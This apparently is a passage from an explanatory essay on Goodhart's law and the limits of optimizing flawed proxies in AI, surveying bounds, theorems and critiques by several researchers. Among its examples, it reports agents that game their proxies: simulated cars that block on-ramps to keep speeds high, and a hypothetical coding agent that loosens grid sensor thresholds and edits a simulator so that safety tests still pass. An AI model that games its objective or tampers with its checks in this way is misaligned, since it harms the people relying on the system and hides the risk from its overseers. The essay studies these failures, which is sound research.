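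Few proxies are that reliable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Even a small ε can be too large when an agent acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent whose proxy gives a slight reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a means. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 1,000 once every million steps, or 0.001 a step, and the proxy mistakenly gives 0.01 a step for staying in that state. The agent stays there forever and achieves nothing. The bound allows a loss of 0.02 a step, which is more than the 0.001 a step the agent could have obtained.

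Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more useful bound. They start from a base policy, which is some familiar way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving or a language model's answers before optimization. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with true value across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For any new policy,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

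where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The last term, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the old. To calculate it, take how many times more often the new policy produces each situation and action than the base policy does, average that ratio over the new policy's behavior, and subtract 1. A selector who accepts only the top tenth of what the base policy produces makes each accepted item ten times as common, so χ² is 9.

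The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to true value and a remainder with variance 1 − r². An optimizer can raise the score by raising only the remainder, but a given change in the probabilities of outcomes can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula. Any gain in score beyond that must come from true value.

This is the best support for the optimistic conclusion, because it doesn't require bell curves, light tails or independent errors. It does require that the new policy take only actions that the base policy sometimes takes. People can also estimate r by judging a sample of ordinary behavior.

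But the guarantee is weak under hard selection. The table applies the formula to a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores. Gains are in standard deviations of true value.

| Accepted on the proxy | Guaranteed gain | Gain if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 20% | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Top 10% | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 5% | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| Top 1% | −1.86 | 2.40 |

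The guarantee holds only down to about the top 4%. With stricter cutoffs, χ² grows roughly in proportion to one over the accepted fraction, while the average score rises slowly. If the correlation is below about 0.6, no cutoff on a normal proxy guarantees a gain.

Stopping early can still be worthwhile, despite the gain it gives up. In the pool where one option in 10,000 was strange and harmful, the proxy had a correlation of 0.89. A selector who stopped when the guarantee no longer held would have accepted about the top 5% and achieved about two-thirds of the largest gain available from the proxy. The strange options would still have been far too rare to matter.

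Thomas Kwa pointed out that chi-squared divergence works here where KL divergence doesn't. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy that gave an answer scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred had a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² is about 90,000. Kwa also considers the limit on χ² restrictive. The new policy can't be enormously more likely than the old one to achieve anything, so the method mainly helps when the old policy is already capable.

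Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a chi-squared penalty it rose to −1,150, close to the −930 from training directly on the true objective. A simulation of insulin doses gave a similar result, but in a pandemic simulation even the best penalty captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. The results with a penalty are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding that strength required the true score, which a real designer wouldn't have.

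The penalty also has to apply to the situations an agent ends up in. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks normal at every step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing unusual actions alone generally can't guarantee anything. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works through a long task.

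### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known argument against bounded losses. In its model, an optimizer with limited resources sacrifices the features its proxy omits. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted feature must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources on one the proxy includes, and score higher.

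The paper's example is a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and nothing can go below zero. An optimizer that maximizes only revenue and engagement shifts resources toward them. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

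In that example the loss is small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some feature the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds both conditions unsatisfactory. The theorem shows that optimization would be terrible if the omitted features could fall far enough, but perhaps they can't. If all four features of the recommender had started at 3, for a total of 12, the same optimization would have made things better. The first condition also excludes any true value that has a worst possible level, although a proxy can still do harm in such cases.

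Neth proposes a simpler condition: some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it reaches that minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, completely optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. The condition is hard to deny if the omitted feature is breathable air. But we can't tell from it how bad the result will be or how long it will take.

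Sam Marks, who works on AI safety, questioned whether an optimizer can vary the model's features separately at all, whereas other critics had objected that the model assumes trade-offs everywhere. An agent chooses actions, and each action affects many things that people value, so it is often hard to increase one without also increasing others. The more of these things the proxy includes, the harder it becomes to improve them while ruining the rest.

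On this view, each level of capability has a margin of error. If the proxy is within that margin, optimizing it gives people roughly what they want, because the optimizer can't separate the features they value. A more capable optimizer can separate more of them, so the margin shrinks. Marks describes a race between capabilities and methods for learning what people value, and doesn't claim to know which will win. Ordinary markets, which optimize for profit and good reviews, might provide some evidence. If they already sell people air conditioners that serve them badly, the margin may be narrow.

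Marks's argument gives a reason to expect bounded losses at a given level of capability. It also implies that a fixed proxy that works well today will eventually fail, and experience with weak optimizers can't show when.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also concerns a fixed proxy. But they show that true value can reach its maximum if people keep switching the proxy to the features that currently matter most and least, and the optimizer leaves the others alone. Dairy breeders did a much cruder version of this when they added fertility to their targets. Neth replies that the full method requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. A less demanding rule is to stop when things start to get worse, but this works only if people notice the decline in time and, when the optimizer is an AI system, it lets them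 switch it off.

### When there are too many outcomes to describe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent judged only by results. The agent understands its environment well enough to bring about whichever attainable outcome scores highest on the proxy, but people can tell it only a limited amount about what they want.

They give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The agent optimizes a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid at risk of a huge blackout. People could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

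Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about people's wishes a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest. D measures how much better the result has to be than the result of pursuing a random goal. The division by p is needed because most individual outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy must have about 1/p acceptable outcomes near the top of its ranking.

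Suppose an acceptable result is worth at least 0.5, a random goal yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000. But language models also learn from far more than half a gigabyte of text, and much of it is about what people want.

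Marklund and colleagues get a far larger requirement, millions or billions of terabytes, by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome. A complete description of an outcome might well be that long, but D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. It grows by less than one bit each time their share halves, so it reaches terabytes only if almost no outcomes are acceptable.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single line in a log file. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are all attainable or all unattainable. However, a group could be as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody tampers with the simulator". A capable agent could almost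 always achieve some outcome in that group, so p would be close to 1 and a few bits might be enough. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on how well a proxy generalizes from the cases people have judged to the ones they haven't.

They also prove that, however little people can communicate, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will do better than acting without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. So they agree with the optimistic argument about moderate optimization, and disagree only about what a very capable agent does with the same proxy.

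### Worse than what?

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, an answer that nobody has judged is about as good as an average one, whereas for Marklund and colleagues, an outcome that nobody has judged is probably a disaster. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is a robot controlled by a random neural network, which knows nothing about what people want but falls over and does no harm. The second is a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. It is also uninformed about what people want, but it is competent, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize.

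The same ambiguity caused a dispute over the term "catastrophic Goodhart", which Kwa and Thomas use when unlimited selection does no better than no selection. One reader objected that this outcome isn't very bad, since "it's where we started from". The reader worried that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm even in the worst case, and proceed at full speed.

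The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. The baseline was also questioned. Developers begin with a model trained to imitate text, then try to align it with what people want. If the second stage achieves nothing, they are left with an unaligned model. If the system is superintelligent, an unselected outcome might mean that it irreversibly puts the world into a random state.

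When errors are independent, the items selected by a cutoff are never worse on average than the pool they came from. This is less reassuring if the pool's own average is bad.

| Pool | A typical member | What the floor promises |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents of 10,000 bits | Gibberish | Probably useless, but harmless |
| A language model's answers before alignment training | An answer from an unaligned model | No worse than before the training |
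| World states that a superintelligent system could create | Possibly a world without people | Almost nothing |

Neth separates two losses that people often confuse. Ideal proxy loss compares the result with the best one available, and actual proxy loss compares it with the status quo. If the recommender starts with a total of 12, the ideal loss is 5.9, but the actual loss is −2.1, which is a gain. If it starts at 16, the ideal loss is still 5.9, but the actual loss is 1.9. The same optimization could therefore help a company with a bad recommender and hurt a company with a good one.

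### When maximizing a flawed proxy is still the best choice

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered a case in which an agent should maximize its proxy as hard as it can, even though it knows the proxy is wrong. The agent has no idea in which direction the proxy errs, so the proxy is as likely to overrate a policy by a given amount as to underrate it by that amount. These possible errors cancel, so each policy's expected true value equals its proxy score.

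People who worry about Goodhart's law believe, more specifically, that the errors are not symmetrical, because the policy that maximizes a proxy is probably worse than its score suggests. In Armstrong's example, a factory's owners want nails but count straight pieces of metal. A powerful optimizer will produce vast amounts of metal and very few nails. It is logically possible that the owners would prefer this, but nobody thinks it likely.

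Armstrong turned this belief into the constraint that maximizing the proxy gives less true value than following some default policy. The proxy must then overrate the maximizing policy, relative to the default, by more than the difference between their proxy scores. An agent that knows this will reduce each policy's proxy score by the error it now expects, then choose the policy with the highest result.

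Suppose doing nothing scores 0, a moderate policy scores 5 and an extreme one scores 10. If errors are symmetrical, the agent picks the extreme policy. Once it learns that the extreme policy is worse than doing nothing, it switches to the moderate one.

A reader pointed out that this achieves little by itself. The constraint applied only to the top-scoring policy, so the agent may find a different one that scores 9.9 and is just as harmful. To avoid that policy too, the agent would have to know that similar policies have similar errors. Armstrong agreed that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".
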